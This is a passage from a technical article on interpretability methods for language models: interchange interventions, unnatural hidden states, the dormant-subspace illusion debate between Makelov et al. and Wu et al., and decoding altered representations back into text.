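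Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and don't claim that results obtained with noise are illusory. On some arithmetic tasks, replacement gave the sharper peak. They recommend replacement where possible, but this requires a comparable name with the same number of tokens. Noise has no such requirement. Researchers still use it at three standard deviations, for example in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) and *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026).

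### Two real states can combine into an unreal one

Replacing a name ensures that both prompts are real texts. But the restored run combines numbers from two texts in one state, as an interchange intervention does, and Grant and colleagues prove that this can produce a state unlike those produced by either text alone.

Suppose the states for one class of texts fill a disc of radius r. Measured from the centre, the source state is (r, 0) and the target state is (0, r), both on the edge. Taking the first coordinate from the source and the second from the target gives (r, r), whose distance from the centre is

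√(r² + r²) = √2 r ≈ 1.41r

The combined state is outside the disc. For a ball of radius r in any number of dimensions, swapping coordinates between two of its points also gives a state at most √2 r from the centre, because each point contributes at most r² to the squared distance.

Among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes avoids the problem. In such a box, the permitted values of one coordinate don't depend on the others, so every combination can occur. This is the positivity assumption again, applied to hidden states instead of tables. Rotating the coordinates, as distributed alignment search does, can help if the states fill a tilted box, but not if they fill a disc, because a disc has the same shape at every angle.

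Real hidden states may not form a neat shape, so Grant and colleagues also measured the effects of three common methods. The first adds the average difference between two groups of states. The second passes states through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each state from a small number of learned features. The third is Boundless DAS, applied to the price task. They compared altered and natural states using the earth mover's distance, the average distance the points of one cloud would have to move to match the other. For all three methods, the altered states were further from the natural ones than a comparison sample of natural states was. Grant and colleagues stress that this alone doesn't make the methods' conclusions wrong.

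### Harmless and pernicious divergence

An unnatural state can have the same effect on later layers as a natural one. If the next layer's output depends only on the sum of two coordinates, then adding 5 to one and subtracting 5 from the other changes nothing that follows. Directions that don't affect a layer's output form its null space. Grant and colleagues call this kind of divergence from natural states harmless to claims about the layer's output. It could still mislead someone studying what each coordinate contributes.

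They call divergence pernicious when it activates a pathway that natural states leave inactive. In their example, a network has three hidden units that each output zero or a positive number, and it answers "A" if the sum is positive. Each class has two natural states. They try to turn B into A by adding the average difference between the classes.

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
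| A, first state | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second state | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first state, shifted | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second state, shifted | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both shifted states give the desired answer, but the first does so entirely through unit 3, which is inactive for every natural state. Someone who looked only at the answers would conclude that the shift had reproduced the network's usual way of recognising A.

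The altered state can also have effects that a test misses. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third answer, "C", and a number representing the context. The first shifted state still gives A when that number is 0, but it gives C at 0.9, where no natural state in the example gives C. Ruling out such dormant changes would require testing every possible context.

### Keeping altered states close to natural ones

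Grant and colleagues reduce the divergence with an auxiliary loss. For each swap, they collect natural states from inputs that already have the combination of values the swap should produce, and average them. In the price task, if a swap should make the price above the lower limit and below the upper one, they use a prompt where both are true. With ĥ for the altered state and h* for this average, the loss is

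½ ‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h*)

This loss term is small when the two vectors are close and point in the same direction. Adding it with a small weight to the usual Boundless DAS loss reduced divergence on the price task without lowering accuracy.

A second experiment used artificial states with ten classes, two coordinates that determined the class and 16 coordinates of noise. A version of the loss was applied only to the directions that carried the variables. Training on answers alone gave an earth mover's distance of 0.032, while training on this loss alone gave 0.007. Accuracy was about the same, at 99.7% and 99.9%. The rotations learned with this loss worked better on groups of classes they had not been trained on. Over 30 training runs, greater divergence was correlated with lower accuracy on new classes.

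A smaller distance makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out. An average of natural states may not correspond to any text either. The method also needs examples of the desired combination. A program can write them for the price task, but if two concepts never occur separately, there would be no examples to average.

Another option is to detect suspicious states afterwards. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for studying reward models, measures how far an altered state lies from ordinary ones, accounting for how the coordinates vary together. It classifies a distant state as harmless if it changes the reward little and as pernicious if it changes the reward a lot. This classification is a reasonable warning but not conclusive, because a successful intervention should also have a large effect, and an alteration that has little effect in one context can have a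 large effect in another.

### The dormant subspace

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how a search can find a direction that seems to store a variable even though the model doesn't use that direction. Suppose the model's internal state has two coordinates. The first differs between two texts, but later layers ignore it. The second could change the model's answer but is 0 for every text. The source text has the state (1, 0) and the base text has (−1, 0).

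Copying either coordinate alone has no effect, and neither does copying the whole state. Now copy only the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2. The source's component is 1/√2 and the base's is −1/√2, so the difference is √2, and the altered state is

(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The second coordinate is now 1, and the answer changes. The first coordinate differs between the texts, while the second affects the answer. No text produces this state, because the second coordinate is 0 for every text.

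Makelov and colleagues looked for this in GPT-2 Small, using sentences like those about John and Mary. The variable was which name came first. They used distributed alignment search to find two directions. One was in the MLP of layer 8, which earlier work had found unimportant for the task. The other was in the residual stream, the running total of what the layers have added. The table shows how much each intervention reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one. A reduction above 100% means the wrong name is ahead on average.

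| What they copied from the source | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| the direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| the same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| the whole state | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, the disconnected part is the part that the name movers can't read, and removing it hardly changes the effect. In the MLP, removing the disconnected part eliminates most of the effect, and copying the whole state slightly helps the right name. The MLP layer turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 of its dimensions have no influence on what follows.

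The test sentences used different names, objects and templates from the training sentences, so the search had not just memorised examples. The researchers could find a direction with a stronger effect even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. This suggests the search can create a causal path through a layer that has learned nothing about the task.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard these directions as reflecting how a network's representations are arranged. Natural states vary along directions that do not affect later layers, so a direction that describes the natural variation well will often have a disconnected part.

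They also argue that removing the disconnected part is a bad test, using a small network built by Makelov and colleagues. The network turns a number x into the hidden state (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second coordinate plus the third, which equals x. Makelov and colleagues regard the third coordinate as the one that genuinely carries x, but according to the reply, this direction fails the test. Copying it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the output to 5, as it should. When the direction's disconnected part is removed, the output reaches only 1.8.

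That figure depends on leaving what remains of the direction at its shortened length. If we rescale it to length 1, as copying along a direction normally requires, the state becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, so the genuine direction passes. The suspect direction, the diagonal between the first two coordinates, also passes, because the network has a single output and removing the disconnected part leaves both directions pointing the same way. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test can't separate the two in this network, although the drop to 1.8 isn't the reason. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial in this example, because rotating the hidden coordinates swaps the two directions' roles.

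The other objection concerns the GPT-2 experiment. Intervening on the direction in the MLP made the model switch names in only 4.2% of cases, although the model solves 91.6% of the original sentences. Wu and colleagues see this as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components contribute to the answer, so a component is important if intervening on it removes almost half of the right name's lead, even if this alone seldom changes the answer.

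Copying the whole state seems the most informative comparison for learning what the MLP normally does, because it gives the MLP values that a real text produced. When this is done, the effect disappears. Two parts of the MLP could still both carry the variable and cancel exactly. Makelov and colleagues can't rule this out, but they find it unlikely that every layer between two communicating components contains such a pair. They recommend searching in the residual stream and checking by other means what the direction does.

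### Turning an altered state back into text

If an altered state corresponds to a text, it may be possible to recover that text and read it. In *Natural Language Counterfactuals through Representation Surgery*, Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024) convert altered representations into text to find out which changes in wording correspond to an intervention. They apply this to interventions on concepts such as gender, and also use the new texts as extra training data to reduce bias in classifiers.

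Reading the text recovered from an altered representation can reveal side effects that a distance or an accuracy score would not show. Suppose someone changes the gender in the representation of a nurse's biography. The recovered text should have a new pronoun and first name. If it is about a male surgeon, the intervention has probably changed the profession too, because gender and profession are correlated in the data.

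The recovered text may also contain the decoder's own mistakes. One can check for these by also decoding the unaltered representation and comparing the two texts. If the biography decoded from the unaltered representation also names a different hospital, the change cannot be attributed to the intervention. RATE compares two rewrites for the same reason.

A decoder will also produce fluent text from a state that no text could have produced. In the two-coordinate example, every text has a second coordinate of 0, so any text the decoder returns for the state (0, 1) must correspond to a different state. Encoding that text again would reveal the mismatch, because the new state would be at least 1 away from the altered one. When the distance is large, the model may treat the two states quite differently.

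### Claims about a model and claims about a defence

How much an unnatural state matters depends on what one wants to conclude. A claim that a model stores a fact in layer 15, or represents names along a certain direction, is about how the model processes real text. If the evidence comes from a state that no text produces, the model may have produced its output through a mechanism it doesn't use on real text.

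Makelov and colleagues show that, across a range of GPT-2 XL's layers, Meng and colleagues' method for rewriting a fact in one MLP has nearly the same effect as an intervention along a single direction. That intervention can use a dormant pathway, which explains why such edits also work in layers that don't seem to hold the fact. The pathway doesn't matter if the goal is only to change a fact, such as making the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but a successful edit isn't evidence that the fact was stored in the edited layer.

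This problem affects defences even less if their developers test them on real text. CISS and the convex hull of name embeddings both use vectors that correspond to no text, but the system uses these vectors both in training and in deployment, so the certificate and the accuracy figures already reflect their effects. These results would hold even if every altered state were unnatural, though a dormant change could still appear in texts that neither the certificate nor the tests covered.
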